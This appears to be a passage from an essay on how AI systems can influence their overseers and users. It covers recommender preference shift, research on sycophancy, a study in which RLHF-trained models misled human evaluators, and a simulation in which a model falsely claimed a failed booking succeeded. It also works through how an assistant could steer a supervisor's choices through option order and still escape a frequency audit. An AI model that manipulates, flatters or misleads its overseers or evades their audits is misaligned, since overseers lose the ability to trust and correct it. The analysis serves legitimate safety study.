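Danziger and colleagues had argued that case order was close to accidental, because it mostly depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers couldn't see how the session was going. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed this after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge on one of the panels. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. According to *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016), Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation, but they didn't report whether it was still as large.

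Glöckner then showed that an unbiased judge could produce much the same pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge who wants to stop for lunch on time will avoid starting a case that looks long, and long cases are more often favourable. In Glöckner's simulation, when five minutes remained, 46 per cent of unfavourable cases could be finished in time, but only 12 per cent of favourable ones. Favourable cases made up 36 per cent of the total, but would make up only about 13 per cent of those that could be finished. The share of favourable rulings would therefore fall steeply towards the end of each session, even if the judge's decision in each case stayed the same.

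This explanation works only if judges have some idea of how long the next case will take, which Glöckner admits is a fairly strong assumption. Without it, Glöckner's simulation reproduced the decline only when it dropped the last 5 per cent of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had, and correlated each ruling with the one before, as in the original data. Glöckner therefore showed that the study had probably exaggerated the effect of fatigue, but didn't prove that the judges were unaffected by it. The original effect was also suspiciously large, at nearly two standard deviations. When 23 laboratories tested mental exhaustion on 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

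In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of exhaustion in the judgments of staff at a national medical advice line and didn't find it.

A little evidence suggests that timing also matters by changing what people compare an outcome with. Tversky and Kahneman describe someone who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a last $10 bet at long odds. He can see the bet as a small risk for a large gain or, if he compares the outcome with what he had at the start of the day, as a chance to break even. Bets on long shots are indeed most popular in the last race. Similarly, a supervisor might be more willing to approve a risky repair after a bad month, and an assistant could wait until then to propose it.

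Overall, though, there is little evidence that an assistant could steer a supervisor just by choosing the time of day to present a case. The parole study is more useful as a warning to anyone who audits an AI. A record of approvals by time of day looks the same if the judge tires, if the weakest cases come last, or if only quick refusals fit in before lunch. An assistant that controls the order of cases could create that pattern, and an auditor could easily attribute it to the judge's hunger or tiredness.

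### Matching the overseer's overall frequencies

An assistant can influence an overseer's choices a lot through the order of options, even if it has to use each order as often as she does. Suppose she makes 100 decisions, each between two options. When she lists the options for herself, she uses each order half the time. The order doesn't affect her choice in 50 of the decisions. In the other 50, she finds the options hard to choose between and picks whichever comes first 70 per cent of the time.

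Now an assistant takes over the lists. It has a favourite in every decision, and it can tell which decisions are the close ones. It lists its favourite first in exactly those 50, and second in the rest:

| | 50 close decisions | 50 other decisions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer lists the favourite first | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Assistant lists the favourite first | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Favourite wins with the overseer's lists | 25 × 0.7 + 25 × 0.3 = 25 | unaffected by order | |
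| Favourite wins with the assistant's lists | 50 × 0.7 = 35 | unaffected by order | |

The assistant's favourite wins 35 of the close decisions instead of 25. Counting how often it was listed first would not reveal the change, because the total is still 50 of 100 lists, the same as when the overseer wrote them. She was just as sensitive to order when she worked alone, but her lists favoured each option equally often, so her mistakes cancelled out. With the assistant's lists, her mistakes all favour the option the assistant prefers.

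An AI matches the overseer's overall frequencies if, over all its decisions taken together, it takes each action as often as she does. It matches her behaviour in each situation if it gives every action the same probability as she does after every history, or

P(a | h, AI) = P(a | h, overseer) for all a and h.

The second condition implies the first if the assistant and the overseer face the same situations, but not vice versa. An assistant that matched the overseer in each situation would list its favourite first in about half of the close decisions, and the favourite would win 25 of them, as before.

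The support assumption requires neither kind of matching. It applies to each situation separately, but both orders are within the overseer's support in every decision. The assistant could list its favourite first in all 100 decisions, although anyone who counted would then notice.

Matching in each situation would prevent this kind of steering, but it is hard to check. An auditor who sorted the decisions by department or by month might find the favourite first in half the lists in every group, because the steering depends on how close each decision was. Even an auditor who knew which 50 were close could miss a more cautious assistant. If it listed its favourite first in 30 of the close decisions and 20 of the others, the favourite would win 27 close decisions instead of 25. Fair coin tosses would also put the favourite first in at least 30 of the 50 close decisions about one time in ten.

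The support limit would work perfectly if the overseer always listed options alphabetically. In each decision, one of the two orders would have zero probability, so the assistant could not choose between them. The assistant can steer her only because she thought the order was too trivial to need a rule.

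## Preference shift in recommender systems

Social media feeds, news apps and video sites use recommender systems to choose which items to show someone and in what order. Other people make the items, so any effect the system has on its users comes from choice, order and timing. The user might have picked any of these items herself, or a friend might have sent it to her. Recommenders are therefore about as close as everyday life comes to an AI that takes only ordinary actions, and researchers have run experiments on thousands of their users.

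The steering assistant changed what the supervisor believed about a filter. A recommender can also change what a person wants through what it shows her. This is called preference shift, and it mostly did not arise in the briefings. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, in the earlier model where an AI's actions can change the reward function, was a preference shift.

### How a recommender gains from changing its users

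Designers usually reward a recommender for engagement, such as clicks, likes or time spent. If they reward it for engagement over a long period, it acquires an incentive to shift preferences:

1. How often a user clicks depends on what she wants.
2. What she wants depends partly on what she has already seen.
3. Some wants are easier to supply than others. There may be more material for them, or the people who have them may click more often or more predictably.
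4. A recommendation that loses a click today can therefore pay for itself by turning her into someone who clicks more tomorrow.

A recommender system can learn to persuade users without being programmed to, because trial and error over long enough sequences of recommendations will favour the sequences that get the most clicks, regardless of how they affect the user.

The user doesn't have to enjoy the result either. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research finding that X's feed favours posts that contradict its users' stated values. The researchers suggest this may be because users reply to posts they dislike. A system that counts replies as engagement would gain engagement by making people more argumentative.

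### A simulation of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates someone's opinions to get more engagement later. Their test compares the policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users want. If the two policies ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the system is exploiting user tampering. This resembles the earlier test of giving the briefing assistant a different file, except that this one changes the user's psychology instead of the file.

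They ran a small simulation to see whether an ordinary learning algorithm would do this. The recommender sends a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. There are five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking either of the others. Articles from the opposing side gradually raise a partisan user's chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to 75 per cent.

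The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the articles on centrist and left-wing sources, which revealed the users' politics. In the second quarter it sent mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. It then sent left-wing articles for the rest of the run, when the users were more left-wing than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users and didn't use the strategy on the centrist, since nothing it could send would polarise the centrist. The same phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

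An invented example shows why this gets more clicks. Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong left user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by a tenth of its current value. Thirty left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles first would get only 0.7 clicks but would raise that chance to the 75 per cent ceiling. The remaining 23 left-wing articles would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

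A reviewer looking at the second quarter would see a left-wing reader getting a lot of conservative journalism, which many people would praise as balance. She might have read any one of the articles anyway. The damage comes from sending her seven in a row to annoy her.

The simulation depends on the assumption that articles from the opposing side polarise people, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites one large field experiment in which more exposure to the other party's content increased polarisation and another in which it reduced it. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they wanted a setting where tampering was possible and did not try to model polarisation accurately.

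They also built a crude alternative that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, and it got a similar number of clicks. This is partly encouraging, because a company might lose few clicks by avoiding tampering. But training kept converging on the tampering policy, because an algorithm that maximizes clicks will favor a policy with even a small advantage. The alternative also had some of the tampering policy's effect, since about three of its ten random articles came from the opposing side.

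### Short-sighted systems

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that it is difficult to remove a recommender's incentive to shape users' future tastes by rewarding it only for the next click. They consider a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience until the audience is easier to predict, perhaps by driving away people with unusual tastes. They call the second method auto-induced distributional shift. The incentive for it can be hidden, meaning that it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't.

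They built a simple game to find out when such incentives stay hidden. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect. In this game the designers want it to defect, because cooperating means giving up reward now to change the situation in the next round. Ordinary short-sighted learners did defect.

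Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many copies of a learner at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners now often cooperated. A copy that cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it receives the extra point when the copies are compared, and the tuning process keeps it. Nobody had changed the reward, and each copy still learned only from the current round, but the tuning process selected for behavior that raised the next round's score.

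Competing copies weren't always necessary. Q-learning, the type of algorithm that Kasirzadeh and Evans used, has none, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time when set to ignore future rewards.

In a toy news recommender, showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the system's predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in the more accurate systems, which predicted over 60 per cent of clicks correctly. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners between groups of users so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple game but failed in the news recommender.

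They built the drift into this environment, so it isn't evidence of how much real readers change. The point about tuning is more general. A company that tests twenty versions of a feed and keeps whichever retains the most users after three months applies the same kind of selection, even if each version is optimized only for the next click. The designers of a briefing assistant would do the same if they kept the version whose supervisor was most satisfied at the end of the year.

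### Predicting preference shifts before deployment

Designers who can't be sure that the incentive is gone might at least check how a recommender would affect people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

In their model of a user, her preferences at each moment are a list of numbers, u, and each item is another list, x. The engagement she gets from an item is the product uᵀx, which is large when the item matches her preferences. She sees a selection of items and picks one at random, with better matches exponentially more likely. Afterwards her preferences may change. The designers see what the system showed her and what she picked, but never u.

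Their method has three stages. First, they gather records of people using earlier recommenders. Next, they train a neural network to estimate each user's current preferences from her history. They can't check those estimates directly, so they train the network to find the preferences that would make her actual next choice likely. Finally, they run the new recommender on the network. The recommender offers a selection, the network simulates a choice, both are added to the history, and the cycle repeats for as many steps as the designers want to look ahead.

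To test the predictions, Carroll and colleagues needed users whose true preferences they knew, so they simulated users. Each user's preference can be pictured as a compass direction that started near 130 degrees. Users tended to adopt preferences that would make them happier with the items they expected to see, while giving some weight to what they already liked. Users whose preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, which allowed a recommender to get more engagement from them.

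The network was trained on 7,500 records of ten steps each, and it predicted users' preferences almost as well as a method that used an exact model of their minds. It also predicted well how those preferences would change under a recommender that was not in its records. It needs an assumed rule for how people choose between items, but it still worked fairly well when the researchers made this rule somewhat wrong.

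A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement drew all the users to one spot on the compass. A short-sighted recommender drew them the same way, but less strongly, so a system can shift users' preferences without aiming to.

### Penalising departures from safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues avoided having to decide which shifts were bad by listing a few kinds of change they considered reasonably harmless, which they call safe shifts, and treating large departures from them as suspect. To measure a departure, they took the items a user had picked and estimated how much she would have valued them if her preferences had followed a safe shift. If the items look much worse by that standard, the recommender has changed her preferences.

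They used two safe paths. On the first, the user's preferences never change. On the second, called the natural preference shift, her preferences develop as they would if a random recommender chose the items. The penalised systems had to maximise the sum of three engagement scores, measured by her current preferences, her starting preferences and her preferences under the natural shift.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
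|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Plain reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but only from users whose preferences had shifted. The items those users ended up picking had no value by their original preferences. The penalty fixed most of this. The penalised version has the highest sum, as expected, since the researchers trained it on that sum, but its users' preferences also visibly stayed closer to both safe paths.

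The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, leaving the penalised system with less engagement than the plain short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

The method also worked when the researchers trained and scored the systems using only the network's predictions, as a real company would have to. The penalised system still scored much higher, but the network overestimated the unpenalised system's total score, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A designer could therefore trust the predictions to rank the two systems, but not to estimate how harmful the unpenalised one was.

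All of these results come from simulations, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would exploit the incentive to manipulate. Real people have more complicated minds than simulated users, and not every real setting rewards a system for changing them.

### What would have happened naturally

To establish a baseline of natural preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a user with a version of herself who could see everything available and choose freely, without a recommender system. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use random recommendations instead, which at least aren't chosen to serve any aim.

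However, a random feed isn't neutral just because it has no aim. In the simulation, the random recommender also shifted people's preferences, towards the opposite end of the preference space from the other two systems. A random feed also depends on what people have posted. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking systems what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. If years of ranking have filled a platform with outrage, a random selection of its posts will be full of outrage too, and anyone who uses that feed as a baseline will count the resulting anger as natural.

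The sampling assistant, which picked findings about the filter at random, was the equivalent baseline for the briefings. Random sampling worked better there because the water is either safe or not, and a fair sample of tests leads a reader towards the truth. A random feed can't do the same for someone choosing between football and politics, because no similar fact settles which she ought to prefer.

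The other safe path, on which preferences stay fixed, has the opposite fault of leaving out good changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics of her own accord, but the system keeps showing her little of it because it relies on an old model of what she likes. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will omit some good ones, and that their penalty will therefore discourage some harmless systems. This would be a serious drawback for an overseer, because the penalty would discourage an assistant from teaching her to recognise a bad water test.

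### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Real users are harder to study than simulated ones because platforms control the feeds. Piccardi and colleagues worked around this with a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds before they appeared. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence.

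The ten-day study took place in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The researchers left the feeds unaltered for the first three days. Of the 1,256 people who completed the study, 727 were in an experiment that moved hostile posts down and 529 were in one that moved them up. About half of each group kept an unaltered feed for comparison. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party's supporters from 0 to 100.

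Moving hostile posts down made people 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and moving them up made people 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports the same number of participants and gives both changes as two points. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that a change of this size equals about three years of the long decline in warmth between American parties. But both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller.

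Of the participants, 74.2 per cent said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. People in the altered groups liked and reposted at about the same rate as everyone else. The change would therefore have been hard for users to notice, and hard to detect in the usual business statistics.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team "didn't remove anything" (*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*). This is true of the group whose hostile posts were moved down, since participants could still find them by scrolling far enough. Few did, and that group's exposure to such posts fell by 91 per cent, so demotion hid posts much as a low search ranking hides pages. In the other group, the extension added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, because the researchers couldn't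 access all of X's posts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that choosing and placing existing posts can change attitudes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

It also involves no incentive. The researchers chose which way to push, whereas the recommenders in the simulations pushed in whichever direction got more clicks.

### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking algorithm that X built for its own platform. In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the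 study and the rest the algorithmic one, so the study was two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off.

Switching it on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
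- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats changing little.

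Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain this, because that half of the study had 3,759 participants and the other had only 1,206.

The accounts that people followed suggest an explanation. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more conservative posts, 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off after long use kept following the same accounts,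 so much of its influence remained.

This is the closest these experiments come to measuring a preference shift, since people changed what they chose to see as well as what they thought. It also undermines any rule that would let a system show people only what they might choose for themselves, because after seven weeks with the algorithm those choices included activists they had never followed before.

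Gauthier and colleagues didn't follow anyone through both changes, though. They infer that the effect persists by comparing people who were new to the algorithm with people who were used to it, and the two groups had originally chosen different feeds. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but someone who deliberately chooses a chronological feed may react differently to losing it. Nobody yet knows whether the effect on the newly switched users would have faded after another seven weeks without the algorithm.

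### The null results

Switching X's algorithm on or off for seven weeks had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. Large experiments that academics ran on Facebook and Instagram with their owner, Meta, during the 2020 election also found no effect on political attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* lists three of them. One, reported in Nyhan, Settle and colleagues' *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Another removed reshared posts, and the third replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed.

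According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from an institute at George Washington University, the chronological feed led people to spend much less time on both platforms. It also showed them more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. A sceptic can reasonably argue that if such a large change in what people read doesn't change their politics, fears about preference shift are exaggerated.

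Gauthier and colleagues reply that the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and that they also found no effect from doing so. If a feed influences people mainly early on, by leading them to follow certain accounts, then removing it years later would have little effect. This explanation fits the evidence, but it would be more convincing if someone had found an effect from switching Facebook's algorithm on. Gauthier and colleagues note that differences between the platforms could also explain the different results. In a commentary quoted by Beckwith in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that what is true of Facebook may not be true of TikTok.

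The results on hostility between parties are also easier to reconcile than they seem, because swapping one whole feed for another changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to cause hostility. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, likewise reports that rankings designed to reduce polarisation can do so without reducing engagement. Its main analysis may over-represent patient users, since only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed its browser extension kept it for a week.

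Surveys of individuals may also miss some effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed and finds that it makes the debate as a whole less segregated, because users spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. A survey that asks each user how she feels about the other party wouldn't detect this change.

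The experiments are evidence of modest effects on some attitudes over days or weeks, but much weaker evidence of longer-term effects. When Piccardi and colleagues questioned people the day after their experiment ended, they could no longer detect the anger and sadness that hostile posts had caused in the moment. None of these studies shows a real recommender deliberately steering people through a sequence like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

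### Feed users and overseers

An overseer should be harder to influence than someone scrolling through X. Participants in the reordering experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day and spent about 17 seconds on each. The supervisor reads one briefing about one filter, knows that an AI wrote it, and can ask for the file. Her job is to look for mistakes, while most people open a feed to pass the time.

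Other differences make the supervisor easier to influence. X users also hear about politics from television, family and colleagues, whereas she may get nearly everything she knows about the filter from her assistant. Seven weeks of a feed could change users' views on recent news stories but not their party loyalty. Her opinion of the filter is more like a view on a news story, since she is unlikely to have held it strongly for years.

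Small average effects can also change the supervisor's decisions, even though two degrees of warmth will rarely change how anyone votes. If she approves a filter when she is at least 50 per cent sure that it works, an assistant that raises her confidence by two points reverses her decision whenever it would otherwise have been between 48 and 50 per cent. An assistant that can identify these cases can influence only those, like the one that reordered only the close decisions.

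The difference between switching an assistant on and switching it off makes it harder to check whether the assistant has influenced its overseer. If it were taken away for a month, her judgments might stay the same even if it had influenced them, because by then she may have subscribed to the newsletters it used to quote and got used to asking the questions it used to answer. Comparing her with a similar supervisor who had never used the assistant would be more informative, but the designers would have to arrange this before the first briefing.

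## Sycophancy: influence learned from the overseer's own approval

Recommender systems mostly learn from clicks, but chatbots learn largely from people's ratings of their answers. Raters usually prefer correct answers, but they also like answers that agree with them, and a rating doesn't show which of the two influenced the rater. Training on these ratings can therefore make a chatbot sycophantic even though nobody designed it to persuade.

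A supervisor's slight preference for agreement is enough to produce sycophancy. Suppose she compares pairs of equally good answers about the water filter, and 56 per cent of the time she picks the one that agrees with her. A program that predicts her choices will score agreement slightly higher. Unless something limits it, training for a higher score will produce the agreeable answer nearly every time, even though she chose the blunt one 44 per cent of the time.

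### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in real ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected, and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

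σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

φᵢ is 1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much raters care about that feature, and σ converts the total from log-odds into a probability. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive. Raters also favored truthful responses, so their ratings encouraged sycophancy in some ways and discouraged it in others.

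Agreeing with a user's misconception scored best when the truth was hard to recognise. Sharma and colleagues tested the program that Anthropic used to score answers when it trained Claude 2, comparing its scores for answers that corrected a misconception with its scores for answers that convincingly agreed with it. Agreement scored higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions agreement still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, as each was the best of 4,096 drafts.

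Human raters also made more mistakes as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else, so a wish to have their own stated opinions confirmed can't fully explain this. The replies presumably convinced some raters.

### Exploiting a weakness or changing the judge

An assistant can earn approval it doesn't deserve by exploiting a weakness the overseer already has, or by changing how she judges later answers. If she has always skimmed tables, an assistant that puts a failed test in a table exploits that habit without changing it. But if a year of the assistant's praise makes her so sure of her opinion that she stops opening the laboratory's file, the assistant has changed how she judges its answers.

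Researchers can detect a fixed weakness in people's judgment by having the same judges rate different answers. To detect whether the assistant has changed people's judgment, they have to compare how people who have used it and people who haven't rate the same answers.

The difference matters because designers can measure a fixed weakness once and correct for it. If the supervisor picks the agreeable briefing 55 per cent of the time when two briefings are equally good, designers can subtract that preference from her ratings. But if each round of agreeable briefings adds 0.1 to the log-odds of that choice, after ten rounds she picks the agreeable briefing 77 per cent of the time, and a correction based on the first measurement leaves most of the bias in place.

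### Agreement in deployed chatbots

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now several generations old. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, the assistant often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

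It was unclear at the time how much of this came from feedback, since Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) has since tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. The tendency to give in when a user objects was largely absent from the base models, which had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, so later training doesn't explain all sycophancy.

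Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked beyond factual questions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models affirmed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 posts where members of an online forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

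These studies measure chatbots, not their users, so they can't show whether anyone's judgment was exploited or changed. They do show that the behaviour is ordinary. People also back down when a colleague asks if they are sure, and reassure friends that they did nothing wrong. Nearly all of these answers were ones an overseer might have given, but the models gave them more often.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, objected that this research had not examined how people perceive sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has begun to examine this. Its participants easily told highly sycophantic bots from less sycophantic ones. They tended to trust a bot less if they found it obsequious and more if they found it excited, but how uncritically it agreed with them made almost no difference. A chatbot trained on ratings from people like these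 would learn to be less obsequious but would still agree uncritically.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

The best evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits human weaknesses comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained small open models on two tasks whose right answers they already knew.

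In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. For 250 questions in each task, the evaluators judged answers from the models before and after feedback training, without knowing which model an answer came from. They earned more for correct verdicts.

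For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards, one from a model trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other from a model trained on general ratings of chatbots. For the programming task, they imitated the evaluators' habits by giving a program a score of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
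|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers became hardly any more accurate. With the first reward used for the reading task, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance.

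The answers became harder to judge, but nothing in the experiment changed the evaluators, so this is a clear case of exploiting a fixed weakness. The same people judged both sets of answers, never saw the same question twice, and spent at least as long on the later answers. Wen and colleagues nevertheless describe this as training that weakens people's ability to evaluate.

Whether an overseer might have given such answers depends on the task. Some of the reading arguments contained invented statistics, which an honest overseer wouldn't write. The models had invented evidence before the training too, but less convincingly. Other arguments quoted the passage selectively, which people often do. The study doesn't separate the effects of fabrication and selective quotation, so it's unclear how much of the damage in the reading task a ban on fabrication would have prevented.

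The programming task raises more concern about the support assumption. The trained model wrote tangled programs with few helper functions, which evaluators found hard to follow. It also avoided the common errors they looked for first, and some of its faulty programs passed every test they wrote. Any student might have submitted such a program, yet approval of wrong answers rose by 18 points.

### Simulated users with different weaknesses

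A chatbot that learns from its own users can also adapt to each of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small models on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users rewarded bad advice if it was what they wanted to hear, and within a few rounds the small models learned to give it.

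When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and gave everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. A random sample of its conversations would mostly have shown good behaviour.

In most of these experiments, the simulated users rated answers by fixed rules, so the models exploited weaknesses in the rules without changing them. In one setting, however, the user was undecided about a harmful choice. Users who made the choice had a pleasant experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to steer users towards the choice, partly by leaving out its drawbacks. This is a simple case of changing a judge to gain later approval, but the researchers had built the effect into the simulated users and call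 the set-up unrealistic.

Another experiment comes close to testing a limit on actions. The model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users gave it bad ratings if it admitted the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Williams and colleagues illustrate this tactic with a question about whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather, which a human booking agent might also ask.

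### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also saw cases where the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

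The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well in automated tests, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

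This episode involved real users and a real product, but it is evidence that the judges already had a weakness, not that the model changed their judgment. OpenAI didn't report whether using the update changed how people later rated other answers, and the full update was available for only a few days. Most of what the model said was also well within the range of human conversation, though that range includes encouragement to act rashly, which many friends would give and a careful overseer wouldn't.

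In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. As a first remedy, it promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which should discourage answers that please people today and annoy them next month. But this may carry a risk, because rewarding long-term satisfaction also rewards a model for making its users easier to satisfy, as with recommender systems.

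### What agreeable answers do to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that either supported them or criticised their behaviour. After eight rounds, those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again.

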